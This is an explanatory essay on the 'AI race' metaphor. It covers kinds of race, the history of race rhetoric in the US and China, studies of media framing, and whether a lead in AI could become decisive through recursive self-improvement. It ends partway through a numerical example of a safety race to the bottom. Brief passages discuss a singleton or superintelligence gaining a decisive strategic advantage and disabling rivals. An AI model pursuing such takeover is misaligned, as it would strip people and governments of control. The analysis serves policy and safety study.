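# The race image in AI development, and whether safety research that builds nothing is part of the race

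## What is meant by calling AI development a race?

The "AI race" is the competition among companies, and among countries, to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Executives, politicians and journalists use the phrase, and so do many people who wish the competition would stop. People draw practical conclusions from it about who is ahead and who can slow down without falling behind, and they often disagree because they have different kinds of race in mind. The phrase has also contributed to a dispute among people who work on AI safety about whether an organisation is part of the race if it studies advanced AI and how to make it safe but doesn't build it.

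### Who builds, and who studies

Most people say the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. There is no agreed test for AGI, so well-informed people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies. A later stage, superintelligence, would be AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Some people expect it to follow soon after AGI, because an AI that could do the work of AI researchers could help build a better successor, which could then do the same. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

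The organisations that train the most capable AI systems are called labs, though the leading ones are companies that sell products. The best known in the West are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. "Frontier" systems are the most capable ones at a given time, and "capabilities research" is work that makes AI able to do more. Alignment is the separate work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

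Safety organisations come in several kinds. Theory institutes work on the mathematics and philosophy of how a very capable AI would behave and what it would take to align one. The best known is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, though its work has changed considerably since then. Evaluators, such as the non-profit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, measure what existing systems can do and how dangerous that might be. Policy groups study laws, treaties and company rules. One of them, the Institute for Law & AI, published *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which covers the many analogies people use and dispute in debates about regulating AI. Finally, the labs that build frontier models employ their own safety teams, which have direct access to those models.

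### What a metaphor carries over

*Metaphors We Live By* (Lakoff and Johnson, 2003; first published 1980) gives the standard account of how such images work. It describes metaphor as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". Its main example is argument as war. English speakers attack a weak point, defend a position and shoot an argument down. They also treat the other person as an opponent and plan a strategy. Lakoff and Johnson suggest that if a culture treated argument as a dance to be performed gracefully together, an outsider would hardly recognise it as arguing. Thinking of argument as war also makes it easy to forget that the other person is giving up time in an effort at mutual understanding.

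One borrowed idea brings others along. If time is money, then it is a limited resource, and a valuable one, and people can waste it or budget it. But the borrowing stops somewhere. Nobody who has spent an afternoon on a failed repair can get the afternoon back, and there are no time banks. If everything carried over, as Lakoff and Johnson point out, time would simply be money. (They also hold that most human thought is metaphorical, which some researchers doubt. One can accept the modest point without the grand one.)

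Anyone who calls AI development a race borrows from the footrace, and most parts of a footrace have found a counterpart.

- The runners are the labs or, in political speech, whole countries. Boucher (2021), in *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, notes that the usual telling has the EU struggling for bronze behind the United States and China.
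- There is a track, and everyone on it faces the same way, so that runners differ only in how far along they are. Boucher objects that AI is a range of technologies, which different people use for different ends. A country that believes in the track may follow whoever seems to be in front when it could have chosen its own path.
- There is a finish, usually AGI or superintelligence, and somebody wins. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, a Cambridge talk on how politicians, companies and campaigners speak about AI, adds that people who accept the image also accept that the prize is a good thing to have.
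- There is a clock, so a pause counts as lost ground.
- The public are the spectators. On Stone's account they are there to cheer for a champion who competes on their behalf, and anyone who does not cheer is letting the side down.
- Regulators and auditors are the officials. Stone quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, telling American legislators that "as companies race to be the first" testing should happen at regular checkpoints. Officials of this sort stop the runners from cheating. They have no business asking whether anyone should be running.

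A different image would supply different parts. Boucher suggests an "AI Olympics", which keeps the competition but has many events and many winners.

### Four kinds of race

A footrace is only one of the things that English speakers call a race, and talk about AI draws on at least four.

A finish-line race has a fixed end point, and whoever reaches it first wins the prize. *AI race*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, uses this sense when it defines an AI race as a competition between rival teams to develop advanced AI first. The White House meant something similar in its 2025 AI Action Plan, which urged Americans to win this race "just like we won the space race" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The space race did have an end that everybody could see, when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon.

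An October 2026 column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, gives three conditions for a contest to be this sort of race: there is a definite finish line, crossing it first brings a large reward, and those who finish later cannot get that reward. Without a finish line nobody can be first, and without a large reward there is little reason to hurry. If latecomers can collect the same reward, hurrying gains nothing. The column compares this last case to a few drivers racing each other on a highway while other motorists reach their destinations in their own time. Whether AI development meets these conditions is contested.

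The conditions concern the situation, not how fast anyone is going. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, a post on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, illustrates this with a hall full of chess champions who are playing chess as hard as they can, while every prize on offer is for checkers. They are playing chess, but they are not in a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. In the same way, the fact that several labs are going as fast as they can is not evidence that speed is in their interest. This matters when a lab says that it has to impose risks on other people because it is in a race, since only a race in the incentives could justify that.

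An arms race has no finish. Each side builds up to stay level with the other or ahead of it, and continues for as long as the other does. Britain and Germany did this with battleships before the First World War. An essay in Time describes the trap, in which both sides spend money on weapons and neither gains on the other, yet whichever side stopped would lose. The closest AI example is military. Arbel and Tokson report that the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI be integrated into a range of military systems on the grounds that "speed wins". They describe military AI as a steady accumulation of dangerous capabilities with no fixed end point, which is the pattern of an arms race.

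*AI and arms races*, from the foreign-policy think tank CEPA, nonetheless criticizes the label, arguing that AI "is not an arm" and questioning how anyone would measure who is ahead. The second objection seems stronger to me, since countries in a naval arms race could at least count battleships.

People still often use "arms race" to mean a race with a finish line. LessWrong's *AI arms race*, an entry on a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, defines the term as several parties trying to be first to develop machine intelligence. EA Forum's *Technology race* says that "arms race" often means any technology race. The White House plan also mixes the two ideas. It invokes the race to the Moon, but it promises the benefits to whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", which depends on size at a given moment and not on reaching a finish line.

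One reader objected to the term "arms race" on LessWrong, under a post about Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *AI arms race*, which models teams competing to build the first AI. In an arms race, the reader wrote, you want the stronger force in case of a fight, whereas developing superintelligence is "just a plain old race", in which you simply want to get there first. The reader said the same of building the first nuclear bomb, which involved arms but was not an arms race. A reply pointed out that superintelligence will probably be reached through many lesser systems, each useful in itself, so there is good reason to stay ahead throughout. A further comment accepted this, but kept "plain old race" for a team that designs a superintelligence from scratch. The right term therefore depends on how superintelligence is developed. AI has so far come in steps, and Arbel and Tokson observe that labs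 change places on the leaderboards from month to month. That looks like an arms race, though it could still have a finish line.

In a race to the bottom, each party drops a burdensome standard because its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues model how this could happen to safety. As described on the EA Forum, each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, and the chance of disaster is then 1 − *s*. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, between 0 and 1, is its enmity towards the rival.

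Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 (invented numbers) and both know this. If both take every precaution, the stronger team wins and nothing goes wrong. But the weaker team can overtake it by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.8. The chance of disaster is then a little over 20%, so the weaker team's expected payoff is just under 0.8, compared with 1 − *e* if it lets the rival win, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. If *e* is much above 0.2, the weaker team does better by cutting safety. The stronger team can then retake the lead by reducing its own precautions, and the weaker team can respond by cutting further. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams and extra enmity can both raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill.

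A commenter on the post about the model pointed out that each team picks one level of safety and keeps it to the end, whereas a real lab might become much more careful if its leaders came to think their current work could be catastrophic. The model also assumes a finish line. A race to the bottom doesn't need one, since companies can wear down each other's standards in an ordinary market that nobody ever wins.

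Finally, a race can be against time, with a deadline instead of a rival. Arbel and Tokson warn that it would be extraordinarily reckless to deploy a superintelligence before anyone has learned how to align such systems reliably. For anyone who accepts this warning and expects the labs to continue, alignment research is in a race of this kind, because it has to be done before superintelligence arrives. If the work is late, everyone loses, including the people who built the system.

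### Who has no lane

In a finish-line race, the builders are easy to place. OpenAI and DeepSeek are runners, and one can ask which is ahead. A small institute that spends years on the theory of aligning a superintelligence and never trains a frontier model is much harder to place. Its staff are not spectators, since they work on the thing the runners are trying to build. Evaluators are a little like officials, except that a non-profit that tests a lab's model generally cannot disqualify the lab. Perhaps such researchers are more like coaches, if the labs use their findings to go faster, or like someone who has gone ahead and is warning the runners that the bridge is out.

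Safety researchers who build nothing have a central place in the race against time. But the labs will set the deadline, and researchers can be in a hurry because of the labs' race with each other without having entered it.

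## Who began to describe AI as a race, and who does so now?

Some of the first people to write about a race to superintelligence were philosophers who did not want one. In his essay *What is a singleton?*, Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, imagined a world with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what experts expect from advanced AI, cites the essay to explain what the first state to build a superintelligence might become. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked how far ahead a project would have to be to take over the world, and called a lead of that size a "decisive strategic advantage".

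Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, whose model of a race to the bottom came out in the journal AI & Society in 2016 as "Racing to the Precipice", had no team in the race either. (MIRI, which in its early years hoped to build a superintelligence itself, is a harder case.)

### A Chinese plan and a run of headlines

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan. English-language accounts differ slightly on how ambitious it was. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, the goal was to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the goal as becoming *the* global leader by then, which, unlike becoming a world leader, would require beating other countries.

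American technology and defence circles took notice at once. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in The Atlantic that said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and in a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That September, Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the leader in the world".

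Headlines soon used stronger language. In August 2017 Wired reported that AI "Fuels New Global Arms Race" among superpowers, and by November 2018 Bloomberg had a video called "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) noted in *An AI race for strategic advantage* that this rhetoric was becoming more common, and not only about weapons. They thought it partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced its goals. Some writers objected to the description early on. In April 2018 Elsa Kania argued in Defense One, an American defence site, that the pursuit of AI was more than an arms race, and in December 2019 Tim Hwang and Alex Pascal argued in Foreign Policy that it wasn't one.

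### Counting the rhetoric

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure the trend in their study *Mainframes*. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for the "competition frame", their term for any description of AI development as a race between two or more parties. The parties could be governments or companies, and the contest did not have to be military. Phrases that counted included "arms race", "Sputnik moment", "battle for talent" and "AI rivalry". The researchers then coded each use by whether it was meant to explain the state of the world, motivate people to change it, or criticise the frame itself.

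The number of articles that used the competition frame grew over the period, but their share of all articles about AI peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. At least in these three outlets, readers saw more race talk after 2017 largely because there were more articles about AI. Most writers used the frame to explain, though a growing share used it to motivate or criticise. Among Americans, people in the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used it to motivate. Abroad, members of the French and Russian governments did so most often.

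In *RheFrameDetect*, Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021) built software to do this coding automatically. A keyword search picks out articles that mention AI. Classifiers then identify the articles and paragraphs that contain the frame, and a last step marks the exact words. Ghosh and Loustaunau trained the system on articles supplied by CSET and labelled by human annotators. The annotators applied the frame broadly. They counted a sentence saying that the Chinese firm iFlyTek often beats Facebook in speech-processing competitions, but not "trade war", because it wasn't about AI.

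The software can track the frame across far more text than people could read, but for the history, the paper's most useful contribution is its table of raw counts. Annotators found the frame in 249 of 3,496 Reuters articles about AI, 43 of 537 in Defense One, and 1 of 55 in Foreign Affairs. That makes 293 of 4,088 articles, or about 7%, in what is presumably the *Mainframes* collection. Those 293 articles are spread over eight years, so the 2015 peak may rest on a few dozen or fewer.

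The coding was also less certain than it looks. Pairs of annotators agreed on 97% of articles and 87% of paragraphs, but only about one paragraph in fourteen contained the frame. If the 87% is a plain percentage of all paragraphs, two people marking paragraphs at random at that rate would agree about as often.

CSET's much larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. It compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush. In 2020 competition appeared 728 times, almost as often as the other three combined. Its share of articles about AI again peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off, and was 1.3% in 2020. More than 95% of the articles used none of the four frames.

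That 1.3% is probably too low. Imbrie and colleagues searched by computer for words such as "battle", "rivalry" and "competition" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, a method that misses a lot. *RheFrameDetect* used human annotators, who read a sample from the same news database and found the frame in about 6.5% of the articles about AI, though the two samples may differ in other ways. The computer search could also pick up things that have nothing to do with a race, such as a student contest billed as an "AI competition".

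The competition frame appeared most often in PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. PR Newswire had 380 of the 1,702 uses, compared with 105 in The New York Times. A good part of what was counted as news coverage was therefore companies writing about themselves.

### From ChatGPT to "Winning the Race"

Both CSET studies end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after which the public could watch the companies compete. In April 2023, the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House (2023) listed the claim that AI development is "a race" among the assumptions that dominated policy. In a pitch that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic told prospective investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". More companies also began to name superintelligence as their goal. Meta set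 up a laboratory to pursue it, and the founders of a new company, Safe Superintelligence Inc., said that they would make nothing else.

The American government came to see AI as a race by a different route. In 2021 and 2022, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, officials in Washington went from worrying about the misuse of advanced AI in general to worrying that China might reach AGI first. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. After ChatGPT, as Transformer reports, three ideas spread among policymakers: that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would have a "decisive strategic advantage". That phrase was Bostrom's, and it was now being used to argue for hurrying.

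The companies' race and the national one then began to merge. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024), an essay in Palladium Magazine, describes how the labs went in about two years from promising benefits for all humanity to talking about a contest that one nation would win and the others lose. One of Werner's examples is a Washington Post article by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who warned of what China would do if it managed "to take the lead on AI". Later in 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

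Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, which many Americans took as a sign that their lead was shrinking. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article about how talk of an AI race is used against regulation, reports that OpenAI told the White House in March that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". In May the Senate held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

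In July the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson summarise the plan as calling for the removal of barriers to innovation. It also covered infrastructure, such as data centres and the power to run them, and American influence abroad. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that "Winning the AI race is non-negotiable". International Intrigue's *Ready, set, code* quoted him alongside news from an AI conference in Shanghai the same week. Chinese companies were also racing one another there, with the lab Z.ai claiming that its new model was better than DeepSeek's.

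The language of a race has not softened in 2026. In May, Anthropic introduced *2028* (2026), its paper on competition with China, with the words "It's essential that the US and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments". In August, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In September, while the heads of some labs were asking for a slower pace, Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg and Trump as evidence that the story of a race has taken hold in the United States. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called the language of a race a defining feature of how both the United States and China talk about AI in the essay *Beyond the AI Race* (May 2026).

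### Did companies sell Washington the story?

Transformer's article draws on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors about technology companies as power brokers in the US–China race. The paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, argues that American companies promoted the story of a race with China to get policies they wanted, including looser regulation and military contracts.

An early example is Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in 2018, which followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

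In 2022 Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, won a Defense Department deal worth $249 million. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War," with a code below it that led to a five-point plan.

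The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers in Washington start out in favour of regulating AI but switch to "we need to beat the Chinese" when he brings up China, according to Responsible Statecraft. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat.

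All this is good evidence that companies use the race story because it works, but much weaker evidence that they invented it or don't believe it. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks attribute the framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who regard AI as a matter of national security. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, holds instead that people with industry motives have been its main users since the mid-2010s. CSET found that the motivational uses came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, which fits either account.

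The companies also disagree about what follows from the race. In September 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported from the same event that Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, wanted more of the world to use American technology. Each position suits the speaker's business, but they don't look like parts of a single industry campaign, since AMD wants to sell the chips that Anthropic wants to keep from China.

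Transformer grants that some of these people are true believers. Werner agrees, and finds a deep conviction that AI is winner-take-all in Altman's and Amodei's early writings. Belief and financial interest are hard to separate in Leopold Aschenbrenner's case. After leaving OpenAI, he published a long essay in June 2024 arguing that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. The fund may have been the motive for the essay, but he may also have started it because he believed what he wrote.

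People also disagree about who is racing to AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race was mainly among American companies. If so, a lab that cites China as its reason for hurrying may be hurrying because of another American lab. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Ó hÉigeartaigh still thought it plausible that a leader could at some point turn its advantage into a lasting one.

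A fair amount of evidence counts against this. The head of Alibaba has said that AGI is now the company's main goal. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a broad national effort that combines state industrial policy with leading companies, a large scientific workforce and a vast home market. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) goes further, claiming that Chinese developers have closed the gap at the Communist Party's behest and with its help.

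Kyle Chan gave what seems the most careful account in testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, but China's policymakers and its AI industry as a whole are more focused on "several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient. China's ambition is real, but evidence that it wants to lead in AI does not yet show that it has the same goal as OpenAI.

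### Leaders, laggards and people at the side

Companies describe themselves as ahead but in danger, or as behind and gaining. Zuckerberg gave his 2018 warning as the head of one of the richest technology companies in the world. OpenAI's phrase about a party determined to "overtake us" likewise implies that its country is ahead with a rival close behind. Such claims are useful to a company because a close race gives it both a reason to hurry and a hope of winning. They also had some basis in fact. Werner put China about a year behind in August 2024, and Abiri cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months.

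Governments speak of winning and describe the nation as a single competitor. Trump said in 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others". In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of becoming "a global leader", which is close to what Transformer says China wanted in 2017. Werner points out that when Altman writes "we", he conflates OpenAI with the United States, although an American "us" would exist without any particular company. The same confusion appeared in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), with witnesses and senators tending to assume that American companies promoted the country's values and interests by building AI.

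Critics outside the labs often describe people being dragged into somebody else's contest. Abiri writes that Washington is pressing its allies to deregulate as it does, and concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play". Werner, writing when China was behind, worries that its leaders might take American talk of permanent dominance at face value and decide they had to either catch up or stop the United States by force.

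People who work on AI safety mostly present themselves as outsiders warning about the race. Rendall and colleagues warn of "a race that all humanity could lose", which echoes Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's image of a race to the precipice. But some people from the field went to work for one of the competitors, the US government. Transformer, following a report in WIRED, traces the 2022 chip controls to a handful of officials with ties to CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Transformer also lists CSET among the organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China, though CSET researchers had warned in *Mainframes* that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals". CSET's funders included Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global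 catastrophic risks. Transformer discloses that Open Philanthropy is also its own main funder.

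## Is there a finish line, and a prize for reaching it first?

Everyone quoted so far could be sincere about the race and still be wrong about what kind of contest it is. With most technologies, latecomers can get the same reward as whoever arrives first, so by the Mint column's test there is no finish-line race. The main reason to think AI might be different is recursive self-improvement.

### How a small lead could become decisive

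While people do the research, a lab with a four-month lead has somewhat better products, and its rival reaches the same point four months later. Once AI does much of the research, the leader also has better researchers, so its lead may grow every month. Scott Alexander's blog essay *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes an extreme version, in which people go to bed with China six months ahead of the United States and wake up to find that China has fusion power and starships. Alexander doubts that current methods will lead to anything like this, but he accepts that if it happened, whoever came second would have lost a race.

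A small lead can matter even if self-improvement takes many months. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure that Gan, an economist, borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Progress accelerates because better models speed up research and computing power keeps growing. A lab needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the distance and about 3 to cover the second, so a rival on the same path but four months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished.

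The rival would still finish four months later. The lead is decisive only if the winner can use those four months to stop the rival, or to take something the rival can never get back.

### Electricity, cars and the atomic bomb

Alexander asks who won the electricity race. Thomas Edison got rich, but America gained no special advantage over other countries, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota, which came later, is just as important today as their companies. The computer had so many inventors that it is hard to name a winner, and chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan, far from where any of them worked.

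Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber than the atomic bomb. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI has worse AI rather than none. But a country either had nuclear weapons or did not, since nobody could build a slightly worse atomic bomb that destroyed half a city. Alexander makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI that passes some threshold improves itself without limit and everyone below the threshold is left with nothing comparable.

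Arbel and Tokson reach a similar conclusion about the competition between the United States and China. They argue that it has no natural end, and that one side could win permanently only by using its advantage to disable the other, whether by conquering it, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it forever, or by threatening it with annihilation. They think policymakers who mean this by "winning" should tell the public. A superintelligence might find gentler ways to keep a rival down, and Arbel and Tokson grant that its strategic advantages could be enormous, but advocates of racing who rely on this possibility should explain what those ways are.

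Their second argument is that knowledge leaks, so a lab that hurries ahead can help its competitors advance too. In 2017 Google published the design behind modern language models, the transformer, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release proved that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Rivals can also train on a leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

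A model can match a rival on tests without matching it in use, however. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, claims that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1. They think this had changed by August 2026, when the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had earned Anthropic its fortune. If they are right, the useful part of the knowledge took well over a year to spread.

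Arbel and Tokson concede that companies and countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They attribute this to factories, capital and unwritten know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs.

But frontier AI also needs a great deal of capital. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu put together. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China.

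Finally, Arbel and Tokson doubt that being first brings lasting profits. A social network becomes more valuable to each user as more people join, which protects whichever network grows first. AI models have little of this protection, and customers can switch to a cheaper one. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model, and in July 2026 Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of systems. OpenRouter's users are presumably the customers most willing to switch, so the ranking overstates how readily customers switch in general. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides.

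### How long leads last

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

These figures make the frontier look more contested than it was. Epoch AI counts models, not companies, so the leader changes even when a lab replaces its own model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI stayed in front for more than six months without a break. Epoch AI also counts a change of leader however small the improvement. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5, another OpenAI model, by half a point, well within the margin of error.

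It is also less and less clear what being in the lead means. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it scored 166 on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November Anthropic's next model, Fable 5.2, set a record of 174, higher than the earlier trend would have predicted, according to Bogaart and colleagues. It also passed a Google model to lead a rival index by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of the new model, noted that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index only at its most expensive setting, and that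 the top models tied one setting lower.

Another measure of a lead is how long similar abilities take to become available to everyone. Some developers release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best of these lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. The gap depends on the test, and was six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and about seven for working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten.

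A large advantage in computing power seems to give a lead of months. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, close to what Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored seven months earlier. Those months are useful even if nobody ever wins. AISI values them as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards.

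All of this supports Alexander's comparison with the stealth bomber, but it can't rule out his exception. These short leads all occurred while people still did or directed most AI research, so we can't infer from them how long a lead would last once AI did the research itself.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues show why it might not. They ask when AI progress would be self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing.

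Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a lab needs less computing power to reach the same level of ability. Past improvements affect new ones in two ways. They make the next discovery easier or, more often, harder, because researchers find the easy ideas first. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find further improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another brings about. Progress accelerates by itself if

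(effect of past ideas on new ones) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new ideas) > 1.

As an invented example, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.4% through the stock of ideas and also raises capability by 0.5%. If each 1% of capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8. Because this is below 1, growth gradually dies out, even though AI is helping. If each 1% of capability instead sped up discovery by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate.

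Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration in AI becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch AI's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. By their estimate the current figure is about 9%, below the threshold, but it has been rising, and they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. It relies heavily on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the labs have not published much of the data that would improve it.

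The 9% figure also allows a rough estimate of how much a lead helps a lab extend it. If the gains compound and each lab uses only its own models, a lab two points ahead of another, as OpenAI was of Anthropic in September, would get about 19% more out of its research, which is a small advantage. A lab eight points ahead, the average lead of closed models over open ones, would get about twice as much out of its research as the lab behind it, which is a large advantage.

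Even a real acceleration might stall. AI could become very good at improving some parts of model training while people, or a shortage of chips for experiments, still limited the rest. The result would be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a piece of software uses half of a chip's capacity, improving it can at most double that use. Arbel and Tokson make a similar argument from diminishing returns, and expect the final limits to be hardware and electricity. They note that China may have an advantage in electricity, since it is adding generating capacity quickly and leads in making solar panels. They conclude that rivals will catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential returns.

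Cunningham and colleagues describe a more ordinary loop that already operates, in which better models bring in revenue and the revenue buys chips. This loop may do more to keep a leader ahead than any algorithm, because rivals can copy an algorithm more easily than a data centre. But large firms in many industries have this kind of advantage, and it doesn't create a finish line either.

### What a prize does to safety

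*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes a finish line rather than arguing for one. It supposes that the first true AI will be transformative and works out how teams would then behave. In its model of a race to the bottom, described earlier, each team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

Suppose the stronger of two teams has a capability of 2.0 and takes every precaution, which is a safety level of 1. It scores 2.0 minus 1, or 1.0. The weaker team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.3, so it scores 1.2 and wins because it took fewer precautions. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, or 70%.

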